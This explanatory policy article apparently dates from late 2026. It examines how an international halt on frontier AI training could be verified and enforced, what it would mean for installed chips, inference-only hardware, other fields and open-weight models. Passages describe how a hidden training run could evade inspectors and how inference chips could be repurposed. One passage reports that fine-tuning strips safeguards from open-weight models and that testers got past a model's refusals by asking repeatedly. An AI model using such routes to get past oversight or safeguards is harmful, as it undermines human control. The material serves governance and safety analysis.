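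OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and what it called "internal inference" on 1 October after an 11-day pause, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The word "internal" suggests that the pause applied to the company's own use of its models but not to customers' use. OpenAI does treat the two differently. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have completed their safety training.

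Anthropic's pauses were narrower. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if the safeguards in a 186-page report were in place, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by the end of the month it had paused some of its riskier reinforcement-learning environments (simulated settings in which models practise tasks) for several weeks. This pause did not apply to the Claude models already on sale. In November it announced a pre-training delay of at least six weeks, which was still in effect in early December.

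These episodes support the claim that training can stop while products stay in service. They also suggest that the boundary between training and inference may not be the one that matters in an emergency. OpenAI was worried about what its models might do with tools, which they could do even when they weren't being trained, so in July and September it stopped some inference too. In practice it separated research from serving customers, which is easier for a company to do itself than for a foreign inspector to confirm.

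### From weeks to years

OpenAI decided what to pause, how to check that it had stopped and when to start again. An imposed halt would need outsiders to do the checking, and events in the autumn showed that they are far from able to. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems for safety, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. OpenAI told them it had repaired all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company's own controls were also slow to stop the September run, which should have ended automatically but didn't. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, Business Standard reports.

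The pauses were also too short and partial to show what happens when models stop improving. In August, researchers kept working and smaller training runs continued. OpenAI describes its business as a cycle in which better models bring more users and revenue, which pays for the computing power to build the next models. Two weeks without reinforcement learning hardly disturbs that cycle, but a halt of several years would break it, and the company would have to rely on what customers will pay for models that barely improve.

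Pauses by individual companies may, in one respect, make a general halt look harder than it would be. 80,000 Hours points out that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. A rule binding every developer would remove much of that pressure, but it would have to cover foreign companies too.

But an imposed halt would also change what companies want from the inspection. In September, OpenAI's engineers had good reason to look hard for flaws, because repairing them would let training resume. Under a halt of several years, a company would get no closer to training again by honestly reporting what its chips were doing, and it could use every disputed case of fine-tuning, evaluation or stored data to continue some development.

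## What would happen to the chips and data centres already installed?

Inspectors can check only the chips they know about, so a halt that leaves data centres running must start by counting the chips in them. Governments could then leave the chips in place and monitor them, replace them with chips that are impractical for training, or take them out of service. Only the last option would remove the computing power that today's AI services run on, though replacement would also scrap a lot of working hardware.

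### The world's stock of AI chips

The world had more than 15 million H100-equivalents by January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. They need over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice as much as New York City, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts Google's holdings at about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world's total, which implies a larger global stock of about 20 million at the end of 2025.

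The stock has probably grown a great deal since then. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's data, puts growth at 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that pace, 20 million at the end of 2025 would have become about 60 million by early December 2026. Even the 2025 figures are approximate, because Epoch converts each chip into H100s by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, ignoring other differences that affect how useful chips are, and leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves.

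By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their computing power from cloud companies. A government that wanted to stop their training runs could therefore give its orders to a handful of cloud companies, all of which keep records of what they have rented to whom.

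A halt of a few years can't rely on the installed hardware wearing out, because most of it is new. The stock of computing power has been growing 3.3-fold a year, so chips less than a year old provide about 70 per cent of it, and chips less than two years old about 91 per cent. Large cloud companies usually write off servers over five or six years, although a chip can run for longer. If production stopped and every chip failed at five years old, 91 per cent of the computing power would remain after three years and 70 per cent after four. Owners often retire old chips because newer ones do the same work with less electricity, so without new chips they might keep the old ones longer than they do now.

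### Leaving the chips in place under watch

The MIRI draft treaty would keep nearly all of these chips in use, but nobody could hold more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fill two of Nvidia's standard eight-chip servers. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip (40 per cent of the peak), the 16 chips would take almost five years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit for a training run.

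Owners of newer hardware would reach the limit with fewer chips. Nvidia's B300 is more than twice as fast as the H100, so a single server with eight B300s would exceed the limit. A university that owned one would have to accept monitoring, move the server to a site that was already monitored, or rent computing power instead. The big cloud companies' data centres would become monitored sites but would change little physically.

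Scher and colleagues propose that intelligence agencies and police forces work together to find the chips. They would start with supply-chain records and compulsory reports from owners, then compare these with electricity use, public information and tips from whistleblowers. They could also make challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious, undeclared sites. The treaty's members would track each new chip from the factory so that smugglers could not add to the uncounted stock.

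William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks owners' paperwork would reveal most of the chips. He told Nautilus that a business that buys $10 million worth of computers almost always reports the purchase to the tax authorities, because it would otherwise lose a large deduction. That seems right for companies, but tax records would help much less in finding chips a government bought for a secret project, which is the case a rival government would worry about most.

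Public data would not be enough for this count. Epoch estimates that Google's TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself, amount to almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Governments could narrow that range by demanding the sales and manufacturing records that Epoch lacks.

### Hiding a large run among installed chips

How much such a gap matters depends on how many chips a forbidden run would need. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. With 100,000 H100s, a run of that size would take

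5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 145 days. Fithian's estimate for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship, is similar in scale: probably four to six months on more than 100,000 chips at the Stargate data centre in Texas. The chips there are newer than the H100, so Astra's total was probably larger.

A fleet of that size is hard to hide. It would cost about $3 billion at the 2025 price and need about 70 megawatts at the average power demand of Epoch's 15 million, or more if the chips were actual H100s. Its operator would have to run it for months while persuading inspectors that it was doing something else. Fithian finds this encouraging for a halt, because the methods for checking what chips are doing are still immature and may not need to catch anything smaller.

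However, 100,000 chips are only 0.5 per cent of the total stock of 20 million, and 2 per cent of what Google alone owns. Even if inspectors could account for 95 per cent of Google's computing power, the remaining 250,000 H100-equivalents could repeat Grok 4's training run in 58 days. Fithian says that China as a whole has less hardware than OpenAI. If so, a hidden run would take up a larger share of China's chips than of America's, so Chinese inspectors in the United States would have a harder job than American inspectors in China.

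Chips missing from the count altogether pose the same problem. The table shows how long the missing chips would take to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, given either the stock at the end of 2025 or the 60 million chips that the growth rate implies exist now.

| Share missing from the count | Chips missing out of 20 million | Time for the run | Chips missing out of 60 million | Time for the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
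| 0.5% | 100,000 | 145 days | 300,000 | 48 days |
| 1% | 200,000 | 72 days | 600,000 | 24 days |
| 5% | 1 million | 14 days | 3 million | 5 days |

These times assume that one party controls all the missing chips and has linked them with the fast connections that training needs. If the chips instead belong to thousands of small owners who each failed to register a server or two, they are no use for a large training run. A count that finds 99 per cent of the stock could therefore be good enough if the rest is scattered among small owners, but nearly worthless if it is all in one secret data centre. Inspectors would do better to rule out large undeclared sites than to try to find every server.

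They could not do the same for small runs, since 80 H100s could reach the MIRI draft's limit in a year. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post introducing the research paper *How to Catch a GPU*, suggests that for any such policy, there may be a size of training run below which governments can no longer enforce it. The draft's limit may well be below that size. Catching a violation that small would depend on informants and luck as much as on a register.

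### Replacing the chips

In early October 2026 more than two dozen researchers, including Fithian, the philosopher Wesley Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen, published a working paper on a different way to deal with the stock. Their plan, called a hardwired pause, would end production of chips that can train frontier models and have factories make inference-only chips instead. The AI Futures Project, by contrast, would reserve existing chips for inference by an order that officials could reverse in a day. A restriction built into the chip would outlast a change of government or a quarrel between the parties.

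Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday summarised the plan in an article for Mint. Governments would first halt production of training-capable chips. Owners would register the ones they already had, and inspectors would check that nobody was training on them. Owners would phase out these old chips as output of the new ones rose. Some training-capable chips could survive in "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers would run declared workloads in the open.

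Holliday told Nautilus that the pause might last about ten years. The article allows for a decade or more, depending on how quickly developers learn to train models with less computation. It ties the phase-out to production of the new chips rather than to fixed dates, so the length of the transition depends on how fast factories can make them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that a scheme for making inference-only chips would take one to four years to develop. In 2025 the industry added about 14 million H100-equivalents, bringing its total to 20 million. Factories producing inference-only chips at that rate could replace all 20 million in about 17 months.

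Together these figures suggest the old chips would be gone after roughly two and a half to five and a half years. The transition could be shorter, since the chips companies now use for training and research would not need replacing, or longer if demand for inference kept growing. In either case, the plan would depend for its first few years on registering and monitoring the old chips, as the MIRI draft does. A country that could not trust the count of those chips would have no reason to wait for the new hardware.

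Replacing 20 million H100-equivalents at the 2025 price of about $31,000 each would cost around $600 billion. The actual cost would probably be lower, because newer chips offer more computing power for the money and a chip designed only for inference could be cheaper still. Owners would also lose the old chips' remaining value. The buildings, power connections and cooling would remain useful.

The article concedes that governments might lack the patience to keep cooperating, and that existing chips could undermine the pause if the census missed too many of them. It also concedes that somebody would have to monitor chip factories strictly, and that the companies that own today's best models would become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position, since nobody could train a rival. On the first worry, the article argues that the United States and China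 would be playing a repeated game, in which a country that cheats gains something now but loses the benefits of the agreement later. That argument is weaker for AI than for trade, because a country that expected a decisive advantage from superintelligence might not care what it lost later.

The ten-year moratorium needs both the United States and China. Holliday thinks the United States could pause alone for some time and perhaps draw China in. Fithian thinks outsiders could slow a superpower that refused to join but would find it much harder to stop it.

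### What makes a chip inference-only

Training needs much more memory than inference, because the chip has to keep the intermediate results from every layer so that it can work backwards through the model and adjust the weights. The usual training method takes about 16 bytes per weight, compared with one or two for inference. A model with 400 billion weights therefore needs about 6.4 terabytes for training, the memory of 80 H100s, and at most 0.8 terabytes for inference, the memory of ten. Training also needs fast connections, because tens of thousands of chips must work as one system, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains.

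A designer could make a chip impractical for training by giving it little spare memory, slow connections to other chips, or no way to change a model's weights. Holliday says inference-only chips would restrict the operations that training needs. Manufacturers could also set them up to run only approved models that had passed safety tests.

Restricting chips to running models is difficult because working backwards through a model to train it takes mostly the same multiplications as running it forwards. If a chip is flexible enough to run any model, engineers can often program it to train one. They can also train a model without working backwards, by running many slightly altered copies and keeping the changes that help, although this takes far more computation.

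Chips now sold as inference processors therefore would not automatically qualify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* considered three that existed in 2025: Groq's processors, Amazon's Inferentia and a chip called Sohu. It found that engineers could probably repurpose some inference chips for training without much effort, and mentioned a 2023 blog post describing how someone had done this with Inferentia. Others might already be unsuitable for training because they perform their operations in a fixed order. For the chips to be convincing evidence that nobody was training, manufacturers would have to design them to be bad at it, and expect skilled engineers to work hard to get round the limits.

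Chips labelled for inference can sometimes train models too. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes Trillium, Google's sixth-generation TPU, as focused on inference, yet Google trained Gemini 2.0 on it. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists TPUs and Amazon's Trainium among the hardware suitable both for training frontier models and for serving many users. A buyer who wants one of these chips only for inference therefore still gets hardware that can train models.

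The best candidates for use during a pause are chips built around a single model. The Taalas HC1 has a model's weights built into its circuits, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that it has ten times the performance of a GPU. Its owner can't change those weights, so the chip is of little use for training other models. Eichengreen and his co-authors note that these chips are a poor investment today because better models soon make the built-in one outdated. A pause would remove that problem and might make them the cheapest way to run a model.

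They would also make the frozen models harder to maintain, because an operator couldn't fine-tune the built-in weights to correct a mistake. If someone discovered that the model would help people make a weapon, the operator could filter requests and answers, but correcting the model itself would require new chips. Governments would have to be confident in a model before letting anyone manufacture millions of chips containing it.

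Even inference-only chips that worked perfectly could help a developer break a moratorium. They could generate all the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, which account for 77 per cent of the computation if the model learns from one attempt in ten. A developer with a secret stock of the old chips would need them only for the other 23 per cent, so the same number of hidden chips could support about four times as much reinforcement learning. Inference-only chips could also run agents that help with AI research, unless the manufacturer had restricted the chips to models that refuse such work.

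### The supply chain as a point of control

Governments have much more power over future chips than over installed ones, because so few companies can make new ones. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and it depends on mirrors from the German firm Zeiss. PauseAI's *Building the Pause Button* reports that the advanced memory in AI chips comes mainly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron.

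*AI Breakout Time*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that when only one company supplies a component, governments can control the whole supply chain by controlling that company. It notes that investigators can trace a $400 million purchase, about the price of a lithography machine, much more easily than a $40,000 one. China is the main exception. PauseAI reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC can make AI chips with older lithography machines, though many are faulty. Fithian says that China still needs foreign components and has not come close to building the whole supply chain at home.

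Some campaigners would therefore rely on a halt to chip production. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, another LessWrong essay, argues that governments can't control the spread of ideas or code and that a data centre is easier to hide than a chip factory. That is a good argument for watching factories. Halting production would stop the stock of chips from growing, but the world would still have the equivalent of 20 million H100s, 200 times as many as it would take to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in five months. Governments would still have to decide what to do with them.

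### Taking the chips out of service

The argument for decommissioning chips depends on breakout time, which is how long a country would need to complete a large training run after leaving the treaty. *AI Breakout Time* borrows the term from the nuclear agreement with Iran. Under the MIRI draft, a country that left could expel the inspectors and begin training on its existing chips almost at once. A million H100s could repeat Grok 4's training run in about two weeks. Ten million, if someone could make them work together, could complete a run 100 times larger in 145 days. Other countries would have only until the run finished to respond. If the chips no longer existed, the country would have to make or buy new ones before it could start training.

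Destroying installed chips works only if production stops too. At the 2025 rate, the world's factories make 100,000 H100-equivalents in less than three days and 10 million in about nine months. If production continued, destroying the installed chips would delay a determined state by months at most, provided it could obtain the new ones.

The MIRI draft requires neither step, because Scher and colleagues trust inspectors to keep track of the chips. A government that trusted the inspectors less, or expected a rival to leave the treaty, could reasonably require one or both.

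Decommissioning could also be partial, depending on the size of the training run that governments fear. To keep a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at least a year away by limiting hardware alone, no country could have more than about 40,000 H100-equivalents, which would mean shutting down almost everything. If only a run 100 times larger were dangerous, the limit would be about 4 million. The five American companies would then have to give up some 10 million of the 14 million they held at the end of 2025, and could keep serving customers with the rest. Nobody knows which limit would be right, because nobody knows how much computation superintelligence would take.

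## How much other computing and AI would a halt catch?

Most of the world's AI chips are used for something other than building or running frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the computing power of all working AI chips at the end of 2025. Anthropic, xAI and the frontier labs at Google and Meta probably brought the total to less than half. Epoch thinks the rest went to smaller language-model companies, open-weight models, image and sound generation, biology, robotics, and systems that choose social media posts and advertisements. Inspectors monitoring frontier developers would therefore also come across many chips that other organisations use.

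### Mueller's argument that AI is just computing

In *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024), Milton Mueller, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, doubts that anyone can regulate AI separately from computing. He argues that "AI" is a loose label for new uses of a worldwide system of devices, networks, data and software. He points out that researchers knew in the 1940s that computers might one day act intelligently, and that progress since then has followed improvements in all four parts of the system. A government that wants to control AI would therefore have to control chip production, cloud companies, data flows and the writing of software. He expects this to harm free expression, competition and people's freedom to try out new uses of computers.

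The Internet Governance Project, a policy group that Mueller runs, applied this to a moratorium in June 2026, in a reply to Anthropic's report on recursive self-improvement. The reply repeated a passage the group had published earlier in the journal *Telecommunications Policy*. The group argued that governments would not trust each other enough to stop and would not want foreigners inspecting their best hardware and software. It also argued that an effective pause would involve "systematic surveillance and control of ICT capabilities worldwide" (ICT is information and communications technology).

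On this argument, a halt would restrict ordinary computing even if nobody wanted it to. If the same chip can render a film, predict a protein's shape or train a chatbot, a rule about chatbots has to apply to everyone who owns the chip. A rule about the mathematics behind chatbots also has to apply to everyone who studies it, including for the other two jobs, if all three rely on similar mathematics.

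Supporters of a halt reply that frontier training uses a small, specialised and very expensive part of the world's computing, and that five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Answering millions of requests a day takes more of that power than training does, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. The reply is convincing about hardware but less so about research.

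### Gaming cards, phones and supercomputers

Scher and colleagues concede that AI chips can't be clearly separated from other chips. Their draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents therefore applies to any chips that could train or run AI models. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if they work on the same job, or if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits a second. Few home internet connections come near that speed, so gaming computers in neighbouring homes would not count together as a data centre.

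A gaming café might exceed the limit, though. A top gaming card is rated at roughly a third of an H100, so about 50 of them in one building would be enough. The treaty's technical staff would presumably exempt the café, but someone would have to write the exemption and check that the owner wasn't renting out the cards at night.

Phones are easier to exclude. Scher and colleagues say inspectors could recognise today's AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But the draft's export rule also covers chips unrelated to AI. Members could sell chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology to a non-member country only if the technical staff authorised and tracked the sale. Nearly all recent phones and laptops contain such chips. The rule would not apply to sales between members, so it would matter little if almost every country joined. In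 a country that stayed out, it could affect anyone who wanted a new phone, and there Mueller's group would be right about the control of ordinary technology.

Scientific supercomputers would be subject to inspection almost everywhere. The draft lists "every supercomputer" among its examples of monitored clusters, though a small machine built from ordinary processors might fall short of 16 H100-equivalents. Military and intelligence data centres would often be covered too, even if they did no AI work. Scher and colleagues would give foreign inspectors less physical access to those sites and rely more on automated checks, although they worry that other members might find this unfair.

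A supercomputer under inspection could still simulate the weather or a nuclear reactor, because the draft bans training runs rather than computation in general. However, slowing the links between machines to prevent training would also cripple a climate simulation, whose processors constantly exchange results. The draft also allows a limit on numerical precision, which would suit such a machine better. Physical simulations often need 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses 16 bits or fewer, so a supercomputer confined to 64-bit arithmetic would run simulations normally and train AI models very slowly. That would still be a poor solution for the many scientists who now use both simulation and AI.

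### Shared software, data centres and methods

Many fields use the same software to train AI models. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* describes work on a workstation with four H100s, well under the MIRI draft's limit. The researchers used PyTorch, a free library for building AI models, and CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, as do developers of large language models. The draft would restrict new methods for spreading a training run across many unmonitored sites, though not existing software. A programmer might well release such a method as an update to a library that biologists also use.

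Data centres are shared too. According to Epoch AI, Google says that about half of its computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers as well as companies using Google's models. An inspector at a cloud data centre would be watching the work of thousands of businesses. If the operator had to switch off chips that the inspector couldn't verify, all of those businesses would lose service.

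Language models and other AI systems overlap even more in their methods than in the machines they use. ESM-1b, an early protein model, is a transformer, like most language models. Its developers hid parts of 250 million protein sequences and trained it to fill the gaps, according to *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models*. Google had trained BERT, an early language model, the same way on sentences. Latent Space, a publication about AI engineering, reports that protein models improve predictably with more computation, a pattern that developers of language models also rely on. The algorithms that pick posts for Instagram are also large transformers, according to Epoch AI.

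A cheaper way to train transformers would therefore help all these fields, whichever one it came from. Mueller's argument is strongest here. A government could not rely on a team's stated purpose to decide whether its research was safe, since a biologist could make the discovery that a frontier developer needed.

### What the research restrictions would forbid

Scher and colleagues would restrict research into training methods that could greatly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the computation required. They would also restrict research into ways to train AI outside monitored sites, make AI chips better, and design faster or more efficient ones. Treaty officials would decide which of this research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Member governments could not fund, publish or teach banned research, and would have to prevent anyone on their territory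 from doing it.

Research on a particular application would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities. The draft lists medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, and says governments should encourage such work.

Scher and colleagues fear that without these restrictions on research, better algorithms would eventually make even consumer computers dangerous. They call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea" and hope that the damage outside AI will be negligible. They accept that the ban may have to be fairly broad within AI. Officials could extend it to different approaches, such as AI modelled on the brain, if one looked likely to produce superintelligence. They also admit that the draft's definition of AI may be too broad and needs refining to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

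A halt seems likely to have more than a negligible effect on other computing and AI. Some of the manufacturing processes for AI chips also produce phone chips, so a ban on improving those processes would probably slow progress in phones and laptops. If a biologist developed a training method that worked equally well on language, officials would have to either suppress a method useful to biology or let general AI improve.

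Officials could also change the boundary at short notice, which could make a laboratory's ongoing experiments illegal within days. If they thought delay was a security risk, the head of the technical body could redefine restricted research immediately, and the change could stand for up to 30 days before the United States and China had to approve it.

### How many people would have to stop

Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI research. They counted 2,708 contributors named in six announcements and technical reports, including those for GPT-5, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Companies such as Anthropic and xAI don't provide enough detail to be counted this way, so Scher and colleagues raised their estimate for all leading AI companies to about 5,000. The number of critical people may be in the hundreds. David Luan,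 then head of an AI research laboratory at Amazon, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant amount of computing power to develop a frontier model.

Wider definitions give much larger numbers. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, roughly a million work in any role at the most relevant hardware companies, and millions or tens of millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

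Governments would interview researchers, track where they worked and protect whistleblowers. American and Chinese auditors would work inside organisations whose work was hard to distinguish from banned research. Scher and colleagues also suggest paying people to do other work, as the International Science and Technology Center did from 1994 by supporting former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful work.

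The estimate of 5,000 covers the people who build frontier models today, so it roughly indicates how many careers a halt would interrupt at the leading companies. It leaves out many others who might make the next discovery, because someone with basic knowledge can learn more, and a new algorithm may need only a good idea and a few chips to test it on. Scher and colleagues accept that a handful of researchers with common hardware could escape notice, though they expect intelligence agencies to find large projects. The restrictions would probably slow research a great deal, without stopping it, by taking away its money, conferences and biggest machines.

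### Objections about free inquiry and surveillance

A halt in the United States would end up in court almost immediately, as Brookings warned in 2023. Its commentary argued that the First Amendment may give a company the right to train a model on lawfully obtained data, although no court had tested the idea. A ban on publishing research would raise a more obvious free-speech problem.

Scher and colleagues answer with precedents. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out. Courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. The best chance to settle it came in 1979, when the US government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case.

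Both sides cite the history of encryption. Until 1996 the US government treated it as a military technology and restricted its spread in the private sector. Scher and colleagues take this as evidence that governments can restrain a field of knowledge outside their own laboratories. The Internet Governance Project describes it as a decades-long attempt to keep strong encryption from civilians so that the state could go on spying. The controls lasted a long time, but they also held back a technology that now protects bank details, which is the kind of loss Mueller has in mind.

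Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse a system that concentrates chips in known places, monitors training and tracks researchers. They think the present course is more dangerous, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave one to ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in the world. They would limit abuse by defining inspectors' powers narrowly, sharing control among several countries and making the system transparent.

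That comparison works only for readers who expect superintelligence. Mueller's group has published research disputing that self-improving software would lead to an all-powerful AI, so it sees the surveillance as a definite harm with no matching benefit. Even people who share the MIRI team's fears might question how control would be divided. At the start, only the United States and China could veto the technical staff's decisions, so a researcher in Brazil or Kenya would live under rules her own government could not block.

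### A university supercomputer

Suppose a university has a 256-H100 machine that physicists, climate scientists and a few AI researchers share. The machine has 16 times the computing power the draft lets anyone hold without monitoring. The university would have to declare it, admit inspectors, update its register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until officials certified their destruction.

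The physicists could carry on much as before. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the AI researchers would need the whole machine for 113 days to reach the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, and a university is unlikely to give one project that much time. But they would reach 10²² FLOP in about 27 hours, and any AI project above that level would have to wait for American and Chinese inspectors to approve it. This procedure would affect most universities more than the ban itself, and the wait would be particularly hard on a doctoral student with three years' funding.

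### A carmaker training a driving model

Carmakers can own enough chips to pass the limit quickly. Epoch AI lists Tesla among the smaller owners of AI computing power it tracks. A company with 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days, so it would probably need an exemption to develop a driving system.

Self-driving vehicles are among the draft's candidates for an exemption, and officials could also presume that a carmaker's smaller training runs were acceptable. But either the United States or China, whose car industries compete, could veto the exemption. The carmaker would also have to show its training code and driving data to inspectors from both countries. The draft would have officials log their access and forbid them to take data away, but this might not reassure a company whose code is its main advantage.

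It is also unclear how narrow a driving model has to be. A system that only steers and brakes is clearly narrow, but a carmaker might get better results by starting from a general model that can already read signs, understand spoken directions and reason about unusual situations. If that model predated the treaty, further training would normally face the tighter limit of 10²³ FLOP, which 10,000 H100s reach in about seven hours. Officials might extend the exemption to this training, but that would let the carmaker improve a general model.

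### A biology model

Evo 2, a model that reads and writes genetic code, would have broken the draft's limit. NVIDIA's *arc / evo2-40b* gives it 40 billion parameters (weights) and nearly 9 trillion nucleotides, the letters of DNA, as training data. The usual rule of six FLOP per weight per token, which *C3P* (2026), a paper on bacterial genes, also applies to genome models, gives

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

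The run took several months on more than 2,000 H100s, according to Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*.

Evo 2 is unusually large for its field. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts its computation at about 150 times that of AlphaFold, the best-known model for predicting the shapes of proteins. By that figure, AlphaFold took about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, barely enough to require approval. Much work in biology uses even less. Preparing the data for *C3P* involved running 26 million proteins through an existing model, which took 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a thousandth of the lowest threshold.

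The limit would catch very few biology models today, but it would apply to them in the same way as to language models. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only slightly more than Evo 2. Any limit low enough to stop another DeepSeek-V3 with a reasonable margin would also stop another Evo 2, unless biologists had an exemption.

Officials might hesitate to exempt genome models, because the exemptions are for work they consider safe. A genome model has no obvious path to superintelligence, but it might help someone design a dangerous virus. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, addressed this kind of risk by setting a special reporting threshold for models trained on biological sequences. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* gives the threshold as 10²³ operations, lower than the order's threshold for other models. The draft leaves officials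 to decide how much the danger from narrow models should count in a treaty about superintelligence.

The existing Evo 2 could stay in use, and researchers could train it further within the limit of 10²³ FLOP. That is enough to train it on about 420 billion more nucleotides, the length of roughly 130 human genomes. With the inspectors' approval, researchers could also train a new model with 6.5 billion weights, the size of a smaller version of Evo 2, on all 9 trillion nucleotides, using about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

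Exemptions would matter more in a long halt. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used for the largest specialised protein models has recently grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year, more slowly than before. At that rate, successors to a model that takes 10²² FLOP now would reach the 10²⁴ limit in just under six years. A six-month halt would inconvenience a few biologists, but if it lasted ten years, much of the field's largest work would need permission from the US and Chinese governments.

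## Can open-weight models be recalled?

Evo 2's weights are public, so biologists who have downloaded them could keep using the model even if a treaty banned it. The same is true of every open-weight language model. Publication is the only form of deployment that nobody can reverse, so a moratorium would leave in circulation any models that developers had already published.

### Why nobody can take published weights back

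Neither a company nor a government can take back a model once its weights are public, as Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* explains. A company that keeps its weights private can end users' access at once, as Anthropic did after the US order on foreign nationals in June 2026. It couldn't tell which users the order covered, so it took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for everyone. The next day, according to Lawfare, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the model. A similar order to Z.ai could have stopped further downloads from its own site, but companies that already had the files could have kept using them.

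Open-weight models are easy to copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to download at a gigabit per second and fits on a portable drive. Hugging Face displays download counts, but these include repeat downloads and miss the copies people share elsewhere, so officials can't use them to determine how many copies exist or who has them. Even someone who obeyed an order to delete the weights could not prove it, since verifiable deletion is, according to Barnett, an unsolved problem.

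A downloaded model can run without any connection to its developer. The largest open models need expensive hardware to run, but far less than they needed for training. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them can hold a terabyte of weights, and 16 leave some memory free for computation. The MIRI draft treaty would let anyone hold 16 H100s without monitoring, so a company could run one of the strongest open models without being inspected.

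Smaller models run on much cheaper machines. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Even if officials removed every AI server in private hands, people with gaming computers could still run models close to the frontier of a year earlier.

Anyone who has a model's weights can also fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behavior. A common method trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the originals unchanged, which takes little more memory than running the model. A few servers are enough, and a treaty limit on fine-tuning could not be enforced against jobs that small.

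People can use fine-tuning to undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models, notes that this is often easy for anyone with the weights. AISI's testers didn't need to fine-tune DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, to get past its safeguards, because it refused tasks only occasionally and they got round the refusals by asking again a few times.

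Many users value that nobody can withdraw these models. Dawn reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI fell from 55 to 33 per cent between January and June 2026, and DeepSeek took the lead. OpenRouter's customers are probably more willing than most to change models, and price also contributed to the shift. But as more businesses move to open models, a government could cut off fewer of them by giving orders to a handful of American companies.

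### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones. The estimate uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which no model was significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average.

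Epoch's test of whether an open model has caught up is lenient. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated them many times from resampled benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. If Epoch instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the delay would be six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, about the same as the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

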